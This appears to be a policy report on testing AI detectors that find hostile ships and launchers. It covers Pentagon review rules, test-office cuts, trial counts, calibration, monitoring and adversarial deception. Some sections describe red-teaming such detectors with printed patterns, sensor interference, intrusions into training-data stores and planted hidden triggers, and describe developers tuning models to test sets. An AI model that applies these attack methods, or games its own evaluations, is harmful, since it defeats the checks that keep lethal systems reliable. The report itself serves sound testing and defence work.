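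When an autonomous weapon needs senior review, three top officials review it twice, before formal development and again before use. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment can require another review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense may waive these reviews. The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules, so the duty to test remains. However, officials use the review before use to confirm that the tests took place and covered realistic conditions, so waiving that review removes the main check that the testing was done.

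Operational testing means trials in realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use the equipment. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the general policy for equipment bought through the Pentagon's acquisition system. A companion document, the department's *Manual 5000.101* (2024), gives procedures for AI. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier engineering tests, but it is only advisory.

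By law, a major weapons programme can't move to full production until it has completed its initial operational tests. A detector can fall outside this rule if it costs too little to count as a major programme, although the test office can choose to oversee smaller ones. The $25 million contract for cameras on five destroyers is far below the size of a major programme. The Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon decided in March 2026 to make a permanent budget programme, is more likely to undergo full testing.

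NGA accredits the vision model itself, which is the most relevant thing to assess, using a common framework to examine how the model's makers built and evaluated it. NGA does not appear to have published a pass mark, a list of accredited models or a rule on exceptions. The accreditation is not fully independent, because NGA also manages the production of many such models. Maven's users also receive output from models other than NGA's. According to CSIS, Palantir showed in March 2026 how the Maven Smart System can take in detections from an outside company's AI. Accredited and unaccredited models could therefore put similar boxes on the same map, and users would need to know which kind of model produced each box.

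JSP 936 requires British defence teams to assess the risks of an AI system, test and validate it for its intended use, and keep monitoring it in service. Senior officers in each part of defence are responsible for ensuring this, and decisions on riskier uses are made at a higher level. Each project sets its own accuracy requirements, so a detector for counting merchant ships can, and should, have a different standard from one for choosing targets. The policy does not oblige the ministry to publish the results, so outsiders can't check either detector.

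The US also publishes little about its testing. The test office produces a public annual report, but detailed results for targeting software are usually secret. When the directive came out, Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, and pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA. Legislative text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the defense secretary to tell congressional committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration. This would help Congress, but the public would still not learn how often the weapon made mistakes.

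### Fewer testers and a faster schedule

The test office warned in its January 2025 annual report that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against technologies such as AI (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). Four months later Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said in a memo that the office had duplicated work done elsewhere, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Duplication could justify some of the cut if the armed services' own testers took over, but those testers work for the services that want the equipment, whereas the central office's director reports to both Congress and the secretary.

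The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's wider testing policies did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. It made 13 recommendations (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025).

Since then, most new policy has favoured speed. A January 2026 strategy prioritised fast adoption, and Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days (by 3 September) and reviewed every year. By early December there was no public report of a new version, though the Pentagon could have issued one quietly. The 2023 text is therefore still the best public guide to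 the rules.

The memorandum still calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security, a test range, and systems that stay reliable outside their intended conditions. Its effect will depend on whether the methods and test range are ready before the software arrives. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the signing, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what would limit the risks if the new directive compressed testing. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The Senate's draft defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons.

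According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a September memo on defences against drones requires officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, issue interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and reuse test results from other services that face the same threat. The memo does not cover ship or launcher detectors. If the Pentagon extended the approach to them, officials would need to reuse results carefully, because the same threat can appear against a very different background. Maven's accuracy, for example, reportedly dropped between Afghanistan and the Philippines.

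Later that month Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare and said the military would test autonomous systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). In October, the officials preparing the command wrote that systems would be expanded or cut based on how they performed in competitions, exercises and combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

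The Pentagon's oversight of AI has not kept up with its use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, puts the number of reported AI uses in the Pentagon at 378. The division that helps programmes follow the department's principles for responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 steps in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The division belongs to the office that is in charge of spreading AI through the department and now oversees the Maven Smart System.

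GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is mildly reassuring because a team that looks for risks should find some. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. This is more worrying, because without monitoring nobody would know when a detector was being used in conditions it had not been tested in. Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage.

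### Fielding now or testing first

Supporters of faster deployment have a serious argument. If a new detector finds launchers that the old method misses, those launchers can fire on a city while the detector is still being tested. An opponent can also repaint its ships before a test office finishes its report. Some faults appear only in use, and engineers can change software quickly. Maven's models became useful in Ukraine within about three months because engineers had real images of the war to train on.

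How strong the argument is depends on how quickly users would notice a bad detector. Let p be the probability that the detector is worse than the method it replaces, d the share of bad detectors that a test would catch, h the harm a bad one does each month, and m the months before users notice. Let b be the monthly benefit of a good detector and t the length of the test in months. If the test never rejects a good detector, testing first does less harm overall when

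p × d × h × m > (1 − p) × b × t

Suppose a good detector would save four lives a month and a bad one would cause six deaths a month. Suppose also that one detector in five is bad, and that a three-month test catches 80% of the bad ones. Testing first is better only if users would take more than ten months to notice that a detector is bad. If the test took one month, that threshold would drop to a little over three months.

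Users notice some errors almost at once, as Maven's first operators in Somalia did. But users may never learn about a launcher that the software did not mark, and the wrong label on the Minab school lasted for years. Errors are also hard to find in combat because the attacker often can't inspect what was hit, as in the Scud hunt of 1991. The argument that systems improve in use is therefore a good reason to field software with visible faults, but a weak one where the main dangers are missed targets and misidentified civilians.

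The people who test a detector should not be the people who built it or whose careers depend on its adoption. Developers can tune software to familiar images without meaning to cheat, as shown by lower scores on new images in several academic studies. But independence does not guarantee a good test. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points out that technical scores may not correspond directly to performance in operations. It also argues that safety rules for tests could be lighter for uncrewed systems, because their failure in a trial puts fewer people at risk. Lighter rules would shorten t in the formula while keeping the test.

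A navy could also start using detectors sooner by setting different requirements for different uses. After a brief trial, it could use a new detector to suggest where to send a patrol, but wait for independent test results before its labels count towards a decision to fire. In urgent cases, it could allow a temporary waiver that expires unless the tests are finished. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a September instruction on Pentagon software that ties operational evaluation to the process that delivers updates. This could let testers check each new version of a detector within days, if they have recent images from the waters where it will be used and enough staff to review the results.

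## Designing a test for a ship and launcher detector

A navy that sets different requirements for different uses must express each one as a number and test whether the detector meets it. Suppose the navy is considering a company's software that searches drone video for hostile missile boats at sea and mobile launchers along the coast. There is no standard method for testing it. An official from the Pentagon's test office was still asking "How much testing is enough?", according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a review of AI testing in the US Department of the Air Force (DAF).

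### The permitted use and its error limits

The navy should first write down where and when crews may use the detector. This description can be as exact as a scenario in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), in which a small drone approaches a camera from 450 metres away at 1 metre a second, at 2 p.m. on a clear winter day in Europe, with the sun in view. The paper's method also requires developers to list awkward cases, such as an object the same colour as its background, and either test or exclude them. The navy's list would include boats beside a pier and launchers under trees. If the navy excludes night, crews have to switch the detector off at dusk.

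The error limits depend on what happens after a report. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the detector finds 18 of 20 hostile vessels among 10,000, and that this many vessels cross the search area each day. Rearranging the formula that links precision to the base rate gives the largest tolerable false-positive rate:

q = sπ(1 − r) / (r(1 − π))

where s is recall, π is the share of vessels that are hostile, and r is the precision the navy needs.

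| Use of a report | Requirement | Largest false-positive rate | Error-free trials needed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff look at the image | at most 300 reports a day | 2.8% | about 105 |
| A second drone goes to check | at most 28 reports a day | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| A ship fires on the label alone | 95% of reports correct | 0.0095% | about 31,600 |

The detector could meet the limit for sending a second drone and still be wrong in 36% of its reports. Launchers need a stricter limit because they are rarer. With 20 launchers among 20,000 lorries, 95% precision allows only about 1 false report per 21,000 lorries. A navy probably could not stage enough trials to justify firing on the label alone, so the rest of this example tests the detector for use in deciding when to send a second drone.

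### Counting independent trials

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. If the true false-positive rate is q, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. To support a rate below q with 95% confidence, the navy needs enough trials to make that chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

For a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, n is 2,995, and the detector must classify all of these harmless vessels correctly. If it makes one false positive, the requirement rises to about 4,740. The navy should set the number of test vessels in advance, because testers who can stop whenever the results look good will approve too many bad detectors.

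Video can seem to supply 3,000 trials in a couple of minutes, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, as in the video of the Belgian frigate, so their results are correlated. With N frames in passes of m frames each, and a correlation of ρ between results in the same pass, the effective number of trials is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 3,000 frames come from 30 passes of 100 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same pass. They are then equivalent to 3,000 / 50.5, or about 59, independent trials. Even with no errors, 59 trials would show only that the false-positive rate is below about 5%, which is 50 times the limit. Filming each pass for ten times as long would raise the equivalent number of trials only from 59 to 60. To get the equivalent of 3,000 independent trials, the navy would need about 1,515 passes of 100 frames, or one frame from each of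 3,000 separate passes.

If a test produces no errors, it can't show whether errors cluster within a pass, so the tester has to guess the correlation. A cautious tester would count each pass as one trial. Thirty passes without an error would then support an error rate below about 10% per pass.

The number of different vessels also matters. In a five-day British exercise that Janes describes, more than 50 cameras and sensors recorded 13 vessels. The exercise was meant to produce training data, and many views of one boat are useful for training. If a detector were tested on these 13 vessels, all unfamiliar to it, and found every one, the result would support only the claim that its miss rate on unfamiliar vessels is below about 21%, however many frames the cameras recorded.

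Staging passes takes a lot of work. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes WINTERMUTE 3, in which the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and its partners collected infrared and radar data at Portland Harbour in March 2025. About 200 people took part over five days. Frazer-Nash's *At the heart of the UK’s largest multi-domain AI defence trial* (2025) reports that warships, tanks and a Chinook helicopter performed coordinated formations and mock attacks, and that Frazer-Nash's staff needed almost five months to plan and set up the trial. Neither account includes the number of passes or any detector's error rate. If a trial of this kind could stage 100 independent passes a day, 3,000 passes would take a month and 31,600 would take most of a year.

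### Keeping the test images unfamiliar

Independent trials are of little use if the detector was trained on the test images or on others from the same recording sessions. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) examined two public collections of drone images. In one, all 39 apparent recording sessions had frames in both the training and test sets. In a modified release of the other, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. A detector could score well on either by memorizing backgrounds.

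Splitting a collection at random doesn't solve this because, as Sharma points out, neighbouring pieces of one satellite image share the same sea state, sensor angle and traffic. Sharma recommends keeping whole regions or periods out of training. Our navy should also keep out some seasons, sensors and ship types.

A 2026 contest shows how much an easy test can hide a model's weaknesses. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the BRIGHT Challenge, in which teams used an optical image taken before a disaster and a radar image taken after it to find each building and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. They first competed on hidden images from the disasters in the training set, which included earthquakes, floods and armed conflict. The final test used two disasters missing from training, a wildfire in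 California and a hurricane in Jamaica.

The best average precision was 0.513 on the familiar disasters and 0.182 on the new ones, achieved by different teams. The team that scored 0.513 scored only 0.069 on the new disasters, so a buyer who chose its system after the first phase would have got less than 40% of the winner's score. The correlation between the rankings in the two phases was only 0.35, probably in part because teams could submit up to 20 entries a day in the first phase and adjust their software to the leaderboard.

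Chen and colleagues acknowledge that two disasters are too few to estimate the drop precisely. The new images also differed in sensor, season and place. But the second-place team had found a similar drop in its own checks, from 0.267 to 0.148, when it kept whole disasters out of training.

The winning team also retrained its software on the unlabelled test images, using the software's confident answers as labels. This and other adjustments raised the team's score from 0.110 to 0.182. The navy should allow this method in the test only if crews will have time to use it in a new area. It should also check whether retraining reinforces the software's mistakes.

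When a test changes several conditions at once, a low score doesn't show which one caused it. *SULAND v2* (2026), which tested landmine detectors on images from Italy and the United States, had this problem and recommends test sets that vary one condition at a time. The navy could first test a new coast with the usual camera, then a new camera on the usual coast, and then both together. It needs the combined test because a deployment may change both at once.

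### Reporting each condition separately

Suppose the navy sends 300 boats posing as hostile past the drone, each in a separate pass, and the detector finds 270 of them. This meets the 90% requirement.

| Condition | Boats shown | Boats found | Recall | Recall supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar coast, day | 200 | 190 | 95% | 92% |
| New coast, day | 60 | 54 | 90% | 81% |
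| Familiar coast, night | 40 | 26 | 65% | 51% |
| All | 300 | 270 | 90% | 87% |

The average looks acceptable only because two thirds of the passes were in the easiest condition. The navy should approve the detector for familiar coasts by day, run more daytime passes on the new coast, and forbid its use at night. It should also report boats, launchers and false positives separately. The BRIGHT scores had the same weakness as this average. Most of the leading teams did reasonably well on the hurricane and very badly on the wildfire, where only the winner scored above 0.1.

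The navy could copy the test design in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026). The paper trains detectors on each of five image collections, tests them on all five, and reports the results in a five-by-five grid, so readers can compare results on familiar and unfamiliar images. It then breaks down the results for the most varied collection by target size and background.

Four sea states, three kinds of light, three distances and two coasts make 72 combinations. Running 59 independent trials of each, enough to support an error rate below 5%, would take 4,248 passes. That is expensive, so testers have to choose which combinations to cover. In *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models*, Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025) vary the season, time and place of the training images, fit a statistical model to the detector's results,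 and use it to decide which images to collect next. In their aircraft-finding example, this improved the detector more than choosing the conditions at random did. They aimed to improve training, but a similar model could direct test flights to the conditions in which the detector seems weakest.

Software can also generate images of the missing conditions. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) proposes this for testers who have a test set but can't see the training data. As with simulated fog, the navy can use such images to look for the detector's weaknesses but should not count them towards the 3,000 trials.

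### Checking the confidence scores

Crews will read a score of 0.95 as a 95% chance that the report is right. A detector whose scores match its accuracy in this way is well calibrated. To check calibration, testers group the reports by score and count how many in each group are correct. Suppose the results on the new coast are as follows.

| Score range | Reports | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
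|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 55% | 5 points |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 65% | 15 points |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 300 | 0.95 | 75% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of reports, and here it is about 16 points. The gap is largest for the highest scores, which a crew is most likely to act on. The experimental Air Force system that was right 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence had a gap of 65 points.

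Engineers can correct the scores by changing the displayed 0.95 to 0.75. But the correction holds only for the mix of vessels in the test. If the share of hostile vessels changes from π to π′, and the vessels otherwise look the same, then

new odds of being correct = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose that 1 vessel in 10 in the test was hostile, and that 95% of the vessels given a certain score were hostile. In waters where 1 vessel in 500 is hostile, only about 26% of the vessels given that score would be hostile. The display should therefore show the assumed share of hostile vessels next to the score and let an intelligence officer change it.

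### Adding decoys and a red team

So far, the crews in the test have not tried to hide their boats. The navy should now repeat some of the passes with painted hulls, radar reflectors, dummy launchers and lorries under camouflage nets, and report the results separately. Then it should hire a red team to look for weaknesses that the testers did not think of.

The most developed public plan for this kind of testing is *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It sets out a two-year programme with two nine-month exercises. In the first, a red team tries to slow down a driverless ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise has four experiments, and the red team starts with existing methods as a baseline.

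The SABER red team gets no passwords or network weights in advance, unlike many laboratory attackers. It can use printed patterns, interfere with sensors, or break into the computers that store training data. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the organisers will vary how much the team knows, and that the team must consider several sensors at once. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an opponent could also attack the sensors, data links and surroundings.

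DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

score = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1, and a, b and c are weights. If all three weights are one third, a printed pattern that halves performance (P = 0.5, T = 0.2, C = 0.1) scores 3.75, and a jammer that cuts performance by 80% (P = 0.2, T = 0.7, C = 0.6) scores 2. The formula helps predict which attack an opponent would try first. It would make a poor pass mark for our detector, because the jammer does more damage despite scoring lower, and a rich opponent might not mind the cost. The navy should instead set a minimum recall under attack.

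Little evidence yet shows how well the SABER approach works. DARPA's *SABER* page states that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". In May 2026 Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in the field tests. No results from either exercise appear to be public, and neither exercise involves ships.

Walter and colleagues have tried a smaller version at sea, on the uncrewed boat Bauza. Their procedure begins with an agreement on what the red team may attack. The team then studies the system, attacks it, judges which attacks an opponent could realistically use, and reports them with suggested repairs. The owner makes the repairs and tests again. For the dangerous trials, the team put the same software on a much smaller boat and kept manual control of the throttle. Our navy could do the same, although the smaller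 boat's camera would be closer to the water and have a different view.

A red team might find no flaws because the detector is strong or because the team is weak. Testers can check the team by giving it a copy of the detector with a deliberate flaw and seeing whether the team finds it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends a similar test for the software that monitors a detector in use. Testers can't try every hidden trigger that someone might have planted in the training data, so they should plant one themselves and check that the software detects the resulting failure.

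### Testing the operator and the software together

An operator will see the detector's reports before a second drone takes off, so the navy has to measure how well the operator and detector perform together. It should test operators alone, the software alone, and operators using the software, all on the same passes. It needs all three results to tell whether the operator improves on the software or merely slows it down.

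In November 2026 DARPA held the final of a contest in which drones and robot dogs helped medics find casualties. The winning team's robots and medics together found all of the casualties, while medics alone found about half, according to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* ("Maryland team won $1.5 million in a DARPA contest"). Herschbach (2026), in *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*, quotes DARPA's director as saying that such contests had "decisively proven" the superiority of human-machine teams. The result is strong evidence that the robots helped the medics, but the reported comparison has no score for robots alone, and people steered the robots for almost 40% of each run. Success at finding casualties is also easier to score than judgements of hostility, because the organisers know where each casualty is and nobody is disguised as one.

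The test should show operators the same kind of images they will see in service and give them the same time to decide. At a trial in Fort Knox in October 2026, driverless vehicles sent each detection as a cropped image to a person who had to approve any simulated shot, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* ("Four autonomous DARPA vehicles search for targets alone at Fort Knox"). A crop can cut out the fishing nets or nearby harbour that would show a boat is harmless. Operators who see the full video in the test but only crops in service will probably do worse in service. They may also have little time to decide. An officer told CBS News (2026) that one targeting decision in an exercise in Morocco took three minutes, compared with two or three hours five years ago.

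Suppose the navy also wants to know whether operators catch at least 90% of wrong labels. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the operators would have to reject 29 wrong labels without missing one. If the testers made half of the labels wrong, they would need only 58 labels, but such frequent errors would make the operators unusually alert. If 1 label in 50 were wrong, as it might be in an easier area, the test would need 1,450 labels, which would take about 73 hours at three minutes each. The navy should divide the work among many operators, because 29 decisions by one careful person are not independent either.

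### Limits for withdrawal and tests after updates

Once the detector is in service, the second drone continues to check for false positives. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector will report about 70 harmless vessels a week as hostile. If the errors are independent, the weekly count will have a standard deviation of about 8, the square root of 70. The navy could withdraw the detector when the count passes 95, three standard deviations above the average.

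If the false-positive rate doubled, the count would almost certainly pass the limit in the first week, but a 20% rise would push it past the limit in only about one week in ten. The navy should therefore also add up the counts over several months. After 13 weeks, a 20% rise would produce about 182 extra false reports, six times the normal variation. Because one rough day can produce many related errors, the limits may have to be somewhat wider in practice.

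These counts don't include missed boats. To measure how many the detector misses, the navy could send 20 of its own boats past the drones each week without telling the operators. At 90% recall, the detector should find about 18, and would find 14 or fewer in only about 1 week in 100. The navy could withdraw the detector if it found 14 or fewer. If recall fell to 70%, that would happen in a little over half of weeks. Mock launchers on lorries could be used for the same test on land.

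The navy shouldn't leave this monitoring to the detector. The National Academies warn that AI models can't reliably recognise when data are unlike their training images, and that the data can change gradually, as when dirt builds up on a sensor. Even an update to the camera's software can change the images. Crews should therefore stop relying on the detector after any such change, or when they leave the approved area, until testers have checked it again.

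The National Academies agreed with the Pentagon's test office that, for systems that can lead to lethal effects, testers should run an operational test before a substantially updated version goes into service. The test could take place in simulation, and small changes would usually need less testing. But a small code change can still have a large effect on one kind of target. Suppose the old and new versions of our detector each find 900 of the same 1,000 targets, so recall stays at 90%, but the new one finds 40 that the old one missed and misses 40 that the old one found. If the 40 newly missed targets are all launchers under trees, the navy should keep the old version for use over land.

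Testers need to keep the images for these comparisons secret and replace them regularly, or developers will tune the software to them, as teams did in the BRIGHT contest. Secrecy doesn't have to cause long delays. A contractor on Project Maven built a system that tested companies' models on withheld images and cut the time this took from months to hours, although it checked only the models' accuracy, not how well they worked within a larger system.

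### Deception that nobody has seen yet

All of these calculations assume that the vessels and lorries in use resemble those in the test, but an opponent will try to make them look different. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of possible paint schemes. Random testing would put its failure rate at about 1%, but an opponent who found one of those schemes could use it on every ship. A larger random sample would not help, since the opponent doesn't choose at random. The navy also can't collect examples of a disguise that its opponent is saving for the first day of a war.

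Engineers can partly address this by holding out whole kinds of deception. They could train the detector on five kinds, such as dazzle paint, reflectors, dummy launchers, camouflage nets and computed patches, and test it on a sixth, such as lorry disguises, then repeat the process with each kind left out in turn. Even if the detector passed all six tests, engineers could claim only that fewer than about 39% of new tricks would defeat it, and only if the opponent's next trick were no cleverer than the first six.

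Simulation can search for failures much faster than a red team can build decoys. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes OpenSBT, a program that changes simulated traffic scenes step by step to find ones in which a car's automatic braking fails. The paper suggests that the same method could find jamming or spoofing that defeats a target-identification model. Researchers have tested the program on braking systems, but its use on target-identification models is still a proposal. It can find only the kinds of deception that someone has built into the simulator.

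The navy can also prepare to recover quickly. A test official suggested to the National Academies that the Pentagon could keep a "war reserve" of training data to rebuild models after an attack on its datasets or models. The navy could rehearse the recovery by having the red team build a new decoy and timing how long the engineers take to notice it, collect images, retrain the detector and pass the tests again. If an opponent changes its disguise every 30 days and recovery takes 10, the detector is unreliable about a third of the time. If recovery takes longer than 30 days, the opponent will change its disguise again before the engineers finish, and the navy should plan to fight without relying on the detector.
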